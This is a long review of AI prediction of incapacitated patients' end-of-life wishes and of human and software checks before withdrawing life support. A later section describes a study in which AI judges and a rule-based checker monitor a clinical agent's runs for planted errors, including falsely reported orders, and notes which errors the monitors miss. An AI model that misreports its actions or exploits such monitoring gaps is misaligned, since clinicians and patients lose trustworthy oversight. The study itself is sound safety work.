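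Other tests of language models have given mixed results. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 correctly predicted people's choices between treatments about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a person to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models shown examples of a person's choices about kidney allocation barely improved at predicting that person's other choices. A simple model trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. Newer models may do better, but larger models are not necessarily more accurate.

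### What the accuracy figures mean

Accuracy in these studies is the share of predictions that match what people said they would want. The table converts each accuracy figure into the number of wrong predictions for 100 patients facing one such decision each. For comparison, it includes two crude guesses based on the answers that Vilpert and colleagues analysed.

| Method | Correct | Wrong in 100 patients |
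|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, all scenarios | 68% | 32 |
| Surrogates, easier scenarios | 78.4% | 22 |
| Single rule for everyone, easier scenarios | 78.5% | 22 |
| Munich model, resuscitation | 70.6% | 29 |
| P4-DT, 12 pairs | 81.7% | 18 |
| Guess that everyone wants resuscitation | 58.6% | 41 |
| Guess that everyone refuses treatment if permanently incapacitated | 92.2% | 8 |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the questions differed in difficulty. The Munich model's 29 errors are fewer than the 41 that would result from assuming everyone wants resuscitation. The guess in the last row has the fewest errors, although it ignores the individual patient. It works because 92.2% of the Swiss respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity. The guess would be wrong about everyone who wanted to stay alive, and they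 account for all eight errors.

Even the 92.2% may be too high. The survey described the option of stopping as forgoing measures that "would only serve to prolong your life and suffering", so some people who chose it may have been rejecting the suffering.

A model that predicts whether a patient would want life support withdrawn therefore needs separate error rates for wrongly predicting yes and wrongly predicting no. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would want a DNR order is worse than the opposite mistake, because doctors and family can still review a decision to treat. He suggests penalising that error more heavily when training a model. This seems right for an irreversible step, though weeks of unwanted treatment are also a serious harm. A model that always predicted "continue" would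 avoid the worse error but be useless.

Earp and colleagues support personalised prediction with a figure of 85% that is easy to misread. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had AI agents answer survey questions as those people would. The agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68% of the original answers. Earp and colleagues are right that 85% accuracy would be much better than that of most surrogates, but the study did not show accuracy that high.

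No study can fully check a prediction about a real incapacitated patient. If staff withdraw treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask the patient whether that was right, and if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed their preferences. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity and comparing predictions with what these people say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

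They also accept that a predictor should aim at choices that fit a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that they would otherwise want. The aim is sensible in that case, but it makes accuracy harder to define. The tests above count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the person's answer, but on this view the answer itself could be wrong.

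### Objections to prediction

Many critics of the population model object that it treats the patient as an average member of a group. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor partly to answer them. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the predictor fails to do so. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. Her family would learn more from that message than from a model's answer, because they could see when she wrote it and whether she was being serious.

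If Alice had never written anything relevant, the model would still answer. It would rely on patterns in other people's writing, as the population model does, but her family might mistake the answer for her own view. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that quotes the patient's statements for and against a treatment, each with its date and source. The tool could miss a relevant statement or reveal secrets, such as an affair, to the family. She suggests having an impartial person review the results first.

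Her argument is strong against a predictor that gives only a verdict, but weaker when the evidence is indirect. Alice may never have mentioned life support, but may have turned down a risky operation and hated relying on other people. A model might combine such clues better than her family could, given how often surrogates are wrong. Studies would need to test whether it does, and whether families would decide better with a page of quotations.

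Earp and colleagues, whose defence appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, suggest that a predictor could give reasons, such as a dated email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. But a language model can invent an email or give a reason that did not affect its prediction. Someone would have to find the original email, so a trustworthy predictor would probably also need a search tool like Marchegiani's.

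Preferences also change. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self", in which a model presents outdated values as current ones. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could use material from recent weeks, while a living will may be many years old. Recent material would not always be enough. In another version of Alice's case, she belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawal in such cases a sin, but recently confided to a friend that she was having doubts. A model trained on all her messages could give the old ones more weight because there are more of them. Her family might make the same mistake, since she had kept her doubts from them.

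Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders would learn to predict that these patients are less likely to refuse resuscitation. Adjusting the model to predict equal rates could override real differences in what people want, but not adjusting it could preserve the effects of poor communication.

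Training a model on what people say they want, as the Munich researchers did, avoids treating doctors' orders as patients' wishes. But the model still has the least data on small groups, for whom the typical answer is most likely to be wrong. Only 48 of the 1,430 people whose answers Vilpert and colleagues analysed lived in the Italian-speaking region, although their views on resuscitation differed most from everyone else's.

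Funer and Hempeler's main objection is that even a perfect prediction is only evidence of what a patient might have decided, whereas people who write an advance directive make a decision and authorise others to act on it. Earp and colleagues largely agree that an explicit choice should come first, and defend prediction for patients who never made one. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose also using predictions to improve best-interests decisions, where no one would have to treat a prediction as the patient's choice.

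A patient could also consent in advance to the use of a predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 patients in which 78.9% would want a predictor used if an accident left them unable to decide. Such consent would allow doctors to consult the predictor, but the patient would still have given no instruction about the treatment itself, so the prediction would not be verified intent. An AI agent would therefore have no authority to treat its own prediction as an instruction.

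Other critics fear that a predictor's precise-looking answer will push families aside or make them feel they must prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and keep people responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the predictor could prompt relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

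*Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports that 33.9% of respondents who had not named a surrogate would prefer their doctors, rather than their families, to decide. Many of those who preferred their families believed that their relatives knew what they wanted, but the 68% figure gives some reason to doubt that belief.

A predictor may be most useful as a check on the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time, the Munich model is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree about 57 patients in 100 and be right about 48 of those, or 84%. They would disagree about the other 43, and doctors would know to look for more evidence. In practice both would often make the same mistake with a patient whose wishes are unusual, so they would be right less than 84% of the time when they agree.

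### Asking before it is too late

AI could also help people state their wishes while they still have capacity. Funer and Hempeler want as much effort to go into this as into predicting patients' wishes. Earp and colleagues point out that decades of encouraging people to write advance directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get the care they want. The two approaches could be combined by having a predictor draft a directive for the person to correct and approve.

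*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested a conversation of this kind in Singapore. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told an AI system based on GPT-4o about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and said whether they would want resuscitation. They saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons only after answering, and could correct it before the next round.

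Participants said they agreed with the AI in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases the AI had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, so it had predicted their original choice in only 56 cases (75%). In those nine cases, the AI's reasoning may have helped people notice something they had missed, or it may have persuaded them to give up what they wanted. Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one of their stated preferences during the session. If an AI system helps someone write a living will, the record should include what the person said before the AI made any suggestion.

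Six participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Some of the group could imagine an AI defending their wishes if relatives disagreed, while others would accept an AI as a proxy only if a human had to approve its decisions.

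## Human confirmation before an irreversible step

Staff who know what a patient wants can still carry out the wrong order if it names another patient, stops the wrong machine or is based on misheard words. Human confirmation requires a named person to approve a specific action before it happens. With a ventilator, that approval has to come before staff remove the breathing tube, because death often follows removal within minutes. Hospitals already use similar steps for spoken orders, dangerous drugs and electronic prescriptions, and researchers have measured how many errors some of them catch. Preventing errors may not reassure the public, since leaving the final decision to a human did not restore approval in the coma experiments.

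### What the approver should see

Suppose a ventilated patient's daughter says "stop it now" about an alarm, and an AI agent misunderstands her and drafts an order to withdraw the ventilator. If the screen shows only "Confirm order?", a busy doctor may click yes. A safer screen would restate the action, the patient, the reason and the consequence. It would show that the order takes this woman off her ventilator, that the agent drafted it because her daughter said "stop it now" while an alarm was sounding, and that the patient will probably die within the hour. A doctor who read that reason would talk to the daughter before confirming the order.

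The person who approves a withdrawal needs the authority to order it, which the law may limit to certain clinicians. The approval should cover only that action, so permission to stop dialysis would not extend to the ventilator. Approval would also lapse if the patient improved or her family raised a new objection before the withdrawal.

A second clinician would then check the order independently, reviewing the record, examining the patient and speaking with the family before learning what the first had concluded. If either clinician was unsure or did not answer, treatment would continue.

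The record should show who approved each decision and on what evidence. Ye and colleagues point to existing technical standards for logging which data an agent read, which tools it used and who approved the result. But systems that combine several tools often lack a complete log, which makes errors hard to reconstruct.

No published trial has tested this whole procedure on orders to withdraw life support. The evidence is about its separate parts and comes mostly from research on drug errors.

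### Reading an order back

In a read-back, the person who receives a spoken order repeats it so that the speaker can correct it. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* (2012) uses aviation as a model for surgery. It cites an analysis of legal claims in which spoken exchanges accounted for about 85% of the harmful events caused by poor communication, and written ones for 4%.

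Staff often skip the step when they are busy. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (2025) reported that teams treating severely injured patients completed the exchange for 111 of 151 drug orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9%). The study was prompted by an earlier accident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive after an incomplete spoken order. A read-back might not have prevented this, because the person repeating the order could have left out the same information.

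Spoken orders are also involved in many intensive care errors. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* (2014) linked 37 of one unit's 58 drug administration errors to spoken orders, though some of that may reflect how often staff there give orders aloud.

An AI agent would have to read back its interpretation of a request as well as the words. If a daughter said "stop it now" about an alarm, and the agent asked only whether she had said those words, she would say yes and the misunderstanding would remain. She would correct the agent immediately if it asked whether she wanted doctors to turn off her mother's ventilator.

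### Checking that it is the right patient

Clinicians fairly often place orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes software that looks for these errors by finding orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for another patient within the next ten. At one large medical centre it found more than 5,000 in a year, or 58 per 100,000 orders, affecting one in 37 inpatients. Phone calls to the clinicians confirmed that 76% of the events were wrong-patient orders. The method finds only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected quickly, so it misses the most dangerous ones.

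The same researchers ran a randomised trial of two confirmation steps. One displayed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click to continue, which reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%. The other made clinicians retype the patient's initials, gender and age, which reduced the odds by 41%. From a baseline of 58 errors per 100,000 orders, the click would leave about 49 and the retyping about 34. Making clinicians do some work clearly helped, but more than half of the errors would remain.

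People also find more errors when someone tells them exactly what to check. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check, and only 60% noticed that the name on a wristband did not match the record.

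### Whether a second checker helps

Suppose one withdrawal order in 1,000 is wrong and each checker misses 10% of wrong orders. One checker would let through one wrong order for every 10,000 orders issued. If a second checker works independently, both miss only 1% of wrong orders (10% of 10%), so one wrong order gets through for every 100,000 issued.

Suppose the second checker follows the first half the time. When the first misses an error, the second misses it every time they follow and 10% of the time otherwise, or 55% overall. The number of errors that get past both rises to 5.5 in 100,000. The second checker is as skilled as before but now provides only half the benefit.

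Real checkers miss far more than 10% of errors. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, planted errors in simulated drug rounds for 82 nurses at two children's hospitals. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs told to check independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%.

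| Checking | Wrong orders that get through, per 100,000 orders |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One checker who misses 10% | 10 |
| Two such checkers, independent | 1 |
| Two such checkers, the second following half the time | 5.5 |
| One nurse, at the trial's rate | 34 |
| Two nurses, at the trial's rate | 22 |

The pairs performed as we would expect if the second nurse had copied the first about half the time, but another explanation may be that some errors are hard for everyone to see. The researchers also found social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share a task. It was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

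The second check did not significantly improve detection among these newer nurses, but it raised detection among experienced nurses from 63.2% to 82.5%. This is a reason to choose an experienced second checker for a withdrawal, as units that require two senior intensivists already do. If the two checkers differ in seniority, however, the junior may hesitate to question the senior.

In practice, the second check is rarely independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 1.0% of those received an independent check, while in 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. Errors were less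 likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, perhaps because they chose the doses that worried them or were paying more attention.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of double checks, ten of which examined why nurses perform or skip them. Reasons for skipping them included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no second nurse nearby and a belief that the risk was low. They recommend concentrating double checks on high-risk situations and giving staff time to do them. They also warn that hospitals often measure whether someone documented the check, which does not show how well it was done.

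Johanna Westbrook, who led both studies above, wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks for drugs. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors and deaths did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. She also estimates that second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital.

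Her case is persuasive for routine drugs, but the argument about time hardly applies to withdrawing life support, which is much rarer than giving a dose. The extra time in her trial was about five minutes per set of drugs, and even an hour would be justified before a decision that cannot be reversed. The lack of independence is a bigger problem. Two doctors who both rely on a mistaken DNR order in the record will make the same mistake however carefully they read it, and an AI agent could make this worse by giving both doctors the same misleading summary.

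### Orders that cannot be clicked through

Software can also prevent a clinician from proceeding. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a clinician can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Some hard stops allow the order only after the clinician takes a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist.

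Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of an alert that almost entirely blocked clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, although none was harmed.

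In the drug trial, a mistaken hard stop kept patients from getting treatment. A hard stop on withdrawing life support would instead keep treatment going, making a wrongful death less likely but unwanted treatment more likely.

The block would also become less effective if clinicians saw it too often. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing many that do not matter. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss real warnings too.

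Overriding an alert can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may know of a good reason for an exception, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how often anyone missed a danger. But an agent that demanded the same confirmation for a repeat blood test as for withdrawing life support would train doctors to click without reading. The agent should require the full procedure only before the few actions that cannot be undone.

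### Why clinicians approve wrong advice

Even a doctor who stops to read may trust the machine too much. Experiments have found that experts show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) discusses a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

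When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of X-rays that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong as often as this one, but staff would have more reason to trust a more accurate system, so its errors could be harder to catch.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The leading diagnosis was right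 90.5% of the time among doctors who received unaltered advice and 76.1% among those whose advice contained errors.

A warning about the particular case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial combined the two cues, so it is unclear which helped. To use the traffic light, doctors must also trust the other AI models, and a false green light could make them less careful.

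Intensive care doctors did better in a test that came closer to a confirmation step. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The doctors chose doses of fluids and of a drug that maintains blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

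The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 92% also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% includes only cases where they would have stopped the dose.

The conditions were favourable because the doctors had no time pressure and had already chosen their own doses, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme. A plausible but mistaken withdrawal order at the end of a night shift would be harder to catch. Eye-tracking data from half of the doctors showed that they did not look at the chart or monitor more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they seem to have rejected the unsafe ones without going back to find out what was wrong.

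Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors six difficult cases on which an AI system often performed badly. Doctors who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed them. The researchers think weak advice prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessments.

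These experiments differ too much to give a single rate at which doctors would catch a wrong withdrawal order. They do suggest that it matters whether the doctor has formed a view before seeing the machine's. A hospital could require the second checker to write down whether withdrawal is justified, and why, before opening the agent's draft. This would take longer but would make it much harder to approve an order just because it was already there.

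The approver also needs evidence that is easy to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and the AI's explanations do not reliably help. To verify a withdrawal order, a doctor may have to read days of notes and speak to several relatives. If the agent's summary links directly to the recording of what the daughter said, the doctor is more likely to listen to it than if they have to search for it.

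### Software that checks the agent

A second AI system could review an agent's work before a doctor sees it, but it needs the underlying evidence as much as a person does. Ghafouri (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* with simulated tasks in medical records, such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering a replacement if it was low. She planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. Some copies used the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high, while others skipped a required test or falsely reported placing an order. Six AI models then judged whether each run contained an error.

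When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish correct runs from faulty ones. Most of the planted errors left the final answer unchanged. If an agent skips a blood test and its summary reads the same as it would have otherwise, a doctor who sees only that summary cannot detect the omission.

Showing the judges what the agent did and what the medical record returned reduced false alarms to 7% and made them much better at finding errors. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the record. This is a good reason to show an approver the record first and the agent's explanation later, if at all.

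Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker that compared the agent's actions with the full record. It tested, for example, whether the agent had looked up a laboratory result before placing an order that depended on it. The checker caught 71% of the planted errors, a majority of the AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97% because they missed different errors. The checker caught every skipped test but no wrong medical codes, while the judges caught every wrong code but only 35% of misreported values.

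Adding more AI judges helped much less. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85, on a scale where 1 means separating faulty from correct runs perfectly. The gain was small because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Using a medical model did not help. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma adapted for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

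The 97% is probably optimistic for real use. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the checker, each faulty run contained only one error, and none of the tasks involved life support. She also selected only correct runs that had passed the checker, so the experiment could not measure its false alarms. But the judges were open models that anyone can download, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models might do better.

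False alarms would matter most where errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. By the same arithmetic, if one drug order in 1,000 were wrong, about 3% of warnings would be real. Across thousands of orders a day, the false alarms would soon cause alert fatigue. Withdrawals of life support are few enough that the false alarms would be tolerable. The same judge flagged about 3% of correct runs, so a unit with 100 withdrawals a year could expect about three needless pauses.

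A rule-based checker for withdrawal could test whether the record contains an assessment of capacity, the name of the authorised surrogate and the agreement of two senior doctors. It could also check that the order names the same patient who was discussed in the family meeting. It could not establish that the surrogate had understood the prognosis or that the patient had really agreed to a DNR order.

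### What happens when someone is unsure

These checks need a default for when someone remains unsure. Continuing treatment is the obvious choice, because staff can still withdraw it later. It also protects the patient if the procedure fails, for example because a doctor never sees the request or a system goes offline.

But this default also harms patients. A patient who had refused ventilation may spend more days sedated with a tube in her throat because nobody can find the signed form. Error reports from Pennsylvania suggest that hospitals may already make this mistake more often than the opposite one.

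The amount of unwanted treatment caused by confirmation depends on how quickly staff resolve doubts. Suppose that one withdrawal order in 1,000 is wrong, and that doctors stop wrong and correct orders as often as the doctors in Festor's study stopped unsafe and safe doses. They would catch the wrong order 83% of the time and delay about 290 correct ones, which is about 350 delayed withdrawals for each error prevented. If staff resolved each doubt in an hour, those delays would add up to about two weeks of unwanted treatment, spread over 350 people. If each took a week, the total would be nearly seven years. This calculation is rough because the rates come from a very different decision, and doctors might hesitate more or less over a withdrawal. Most people would probably accept two weeks of unwanted treatment to prevent one error, but many would probably question nearly seven years.

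The default therefore needs a time limit. Whoever stops the order should record what they doubt, and a named clinician should have to settle it by a set hour, for example by reaching the surrogate or finding the original directive. Comfort care should continue meanwhile. If the deadline passes without an answer, the case should go to a more senior doctor or an ethics committee, so that nobody can prolong treatment by doing nothing. The hospital should count these delays alongside wrongful withdrawals. Otherwise it would see only the errors that the default prevents, and would have no reason to make the checks faster.

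The default should apply only when there is real doubt about what the patient wants or who may decide. If the woman on the ventilator wakes, has capacity and asks the doctors to stop, the second check should confirm that they have understood her. A colleague's disagreement with her choice does not count as doubt, and keeping the ventilator on because of it would override her refusal.

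## How clinicians can oversee AI advice on withdrawal

AI advice may shape a decision to withdraw life support for days before a doctor confirms the order, so a check on the order comes too late to correct that influence. Clinical oversight means that qualified clinicians are continuously responsible for choosing, using, monitoring and overruling an AI tool. It has to cover tools that report what other doctors would do as well as tools that predict whether the patient will die.

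### The Amsterdam system

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at two Amsterdam hospitals for decisions about withdrawing life support. A doctor enters facts about a patient and sees what share of colleagues would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

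The system learned from doctors' judgments of invented patients, not from real patients. Intensivists at the two hospitals first chose twelve criteria that they thought affected the decision. The researchers then invited 75 doctors to take part, and 36 finished (26 intensivists and ten fellows training in intensive care). Each judged 25 cases, which gave 900 decisions.

From these, the researchers estimated a multinomial logit model, which economists use to study choices between several options. The model calculates a score for continuing (C) and another for a limited trial (T), and fixes the score for withdrawal at zero. Each score starts from a constant. Each criterion then adds its coefficient multiplied by its level on the form, where age 40 is level 0, 55 is level 1, 70 is level 2 and 85 is level 3. The scores convert into shares of doctors:

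- Continue: e^C ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- Limited trial: e^T ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- Withdraw: 1 ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)

The table applies the published coefficients to a hypothetical 70-year-old who has stopped improving and would need months more in intensive care. Doctors expect some lasting damage to the patient's heart, lungs and brain. The form uses the New York Heart Association (NYHA) scale, from I to IV, for heart failure and the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) for disability, where 2–3 means slight to moderate.

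| Criterion | This patient | Level | Adds to C | Adds to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Further stay in intensive care | Months | 1 | −0.059 | −0.076 |
| Clinical situation | No improvement (level 0 is deteriorating) | 1 | 1.250 | 0.282 |
| Age | 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty at admission | 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy before admission | Over 5 years | 2 | 0.974 | 0.682 |
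| Suffering | Limited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart | NYHA II | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Lungs | Moderate impairment | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Kidneys | No impairment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | mRS 2–3 | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| Digestion | No tube feeding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient or family values | Disability possibly acceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.786 | 1.303 |

Since e^1.786 is 5.97 and e^1.303 is 3.68, the denominator is 10.65. The model therefore estimates that 56% of doctors would continue, 35% would try for a week and 9% would withdraw. In the next table, one field changes at a time.

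| Change to the form | Continue | Limited trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Weeks more in intensive care, not months | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Severe suffering | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Severe lung impairment | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Age 85 | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Disability most likely unacceptable | 13% | 30% | 57% |

The last change is the only single change to this patient's form that would make withdrawal the most common choice. A doctor who misreads a living will or a relative who misjudges the patient can reverse the result by getting just one of the form's twelve fields wrong.

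The patient's values should count heavily, but the form records them crudely. The doctor can enter only that future disability is "possibly acceptable" or "most likely unacceptable", with no option for a patient whose wishes nobody knows. The field also covers "patient or family values", although substituted judgment is based only on the patient's. A second person should check this field against its source before anyone looks at the percentages.

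### What the percentages mean

The Amsterdam model describes how doctors tend to decide, but it cannot show whether they were right, because the patients were invented and have no outcomes. Thoral and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot explain why the doctors thought a criterion mattered, and that it may reinforce majority opinion. They hope that showing percentages without telling the doctor what to do will reduce the pressure to follow the majority.

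The result also depends on which doctors took part. For the 70-year-old above, with disability possibly acceptable, the paper's coefficients for intensivists give 55% for continuing, 30% for a trial and 15% for withdrawal. Its coefficients for fellows give 33%, 66% and 1%. Ten fellows are too few for a reliable estimate, but a hospital that surveyed different doctors could get different advice about the same patient.

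Even within the group, the model leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Its published fit implies that it typically gave a probability of about 45% to the choice a doctor made, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. That is a reasonable fit for a model of this kind, but it was measured on the 900 decisions used to build the model.

The coefficients are uncertain too. Moving only the two for patient values to the ends of their 95% confidence intervals would put the 57% figure for withdrawal anywhere from 39% to 73%. A doctor who sees only a single figure could easily think it is more exact than it is.

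The invented cases named no disease, and each described the patient at a single moment, whereas intensivists reassess a real patient every day. The doctors all came from two large Dutch hospitals, under laws that let a doctor stop treatment judged futile. Members of the public might also choose differently. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw treatment, and they recommend testing the model with the public and patient groups.

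### Models that predict death

Mortality models learn from the outcomes of past patients. They use information such as age, diagnoses, blood tests and vital signs to estimate the probability that a patient will die within a set period. The system in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) makes 33 predictions, including death within one day, within two days and before leaving intensive care.

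Researchers usually start by testing discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. In predicting death in intensive care, that system scored 0.85 with clinical data alone and 0.88 when it also used electrical recordings of the heart.

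A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong probabilities. Halving every predicted risk, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. Families need the probability itself, so researchers also test calibration. They sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who died. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk will die. Researchers often summarise the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

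*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that the model's raw predictions were less accurate than giving every patient the average risk, because the training method had inflated the predicted risk of death. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, the model did slightly better than APACHE IVa, an established severity score. Its calibration slope, which is ideally 1, was between 0.90 and 0.98 on new patients from the source of the training data, but only 0.72 on patients from other hospitals.

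On its own, a slope of 0.72 would mean that a patient given a 95% risk of death really had a risk of about 89%. The chance of survival would be about 11% instead of 5%, which could change a family's mind. Other models err in the opposite direction. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* found that some predictions bunched too closely together in new hospitals, and recommended checking performance and calibration locally before use.

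Many developers have not done these checks. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI models for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 38 studies reported calibration, 27 tested the model on outside data and three evaluated it on patients as they were treated. The reviewers judged 45 to be at high risk of bias. The models usually ranked patients by risk better than conventional scores did where a direct comparison was possible, so they may well be useful once they have been properly tested.

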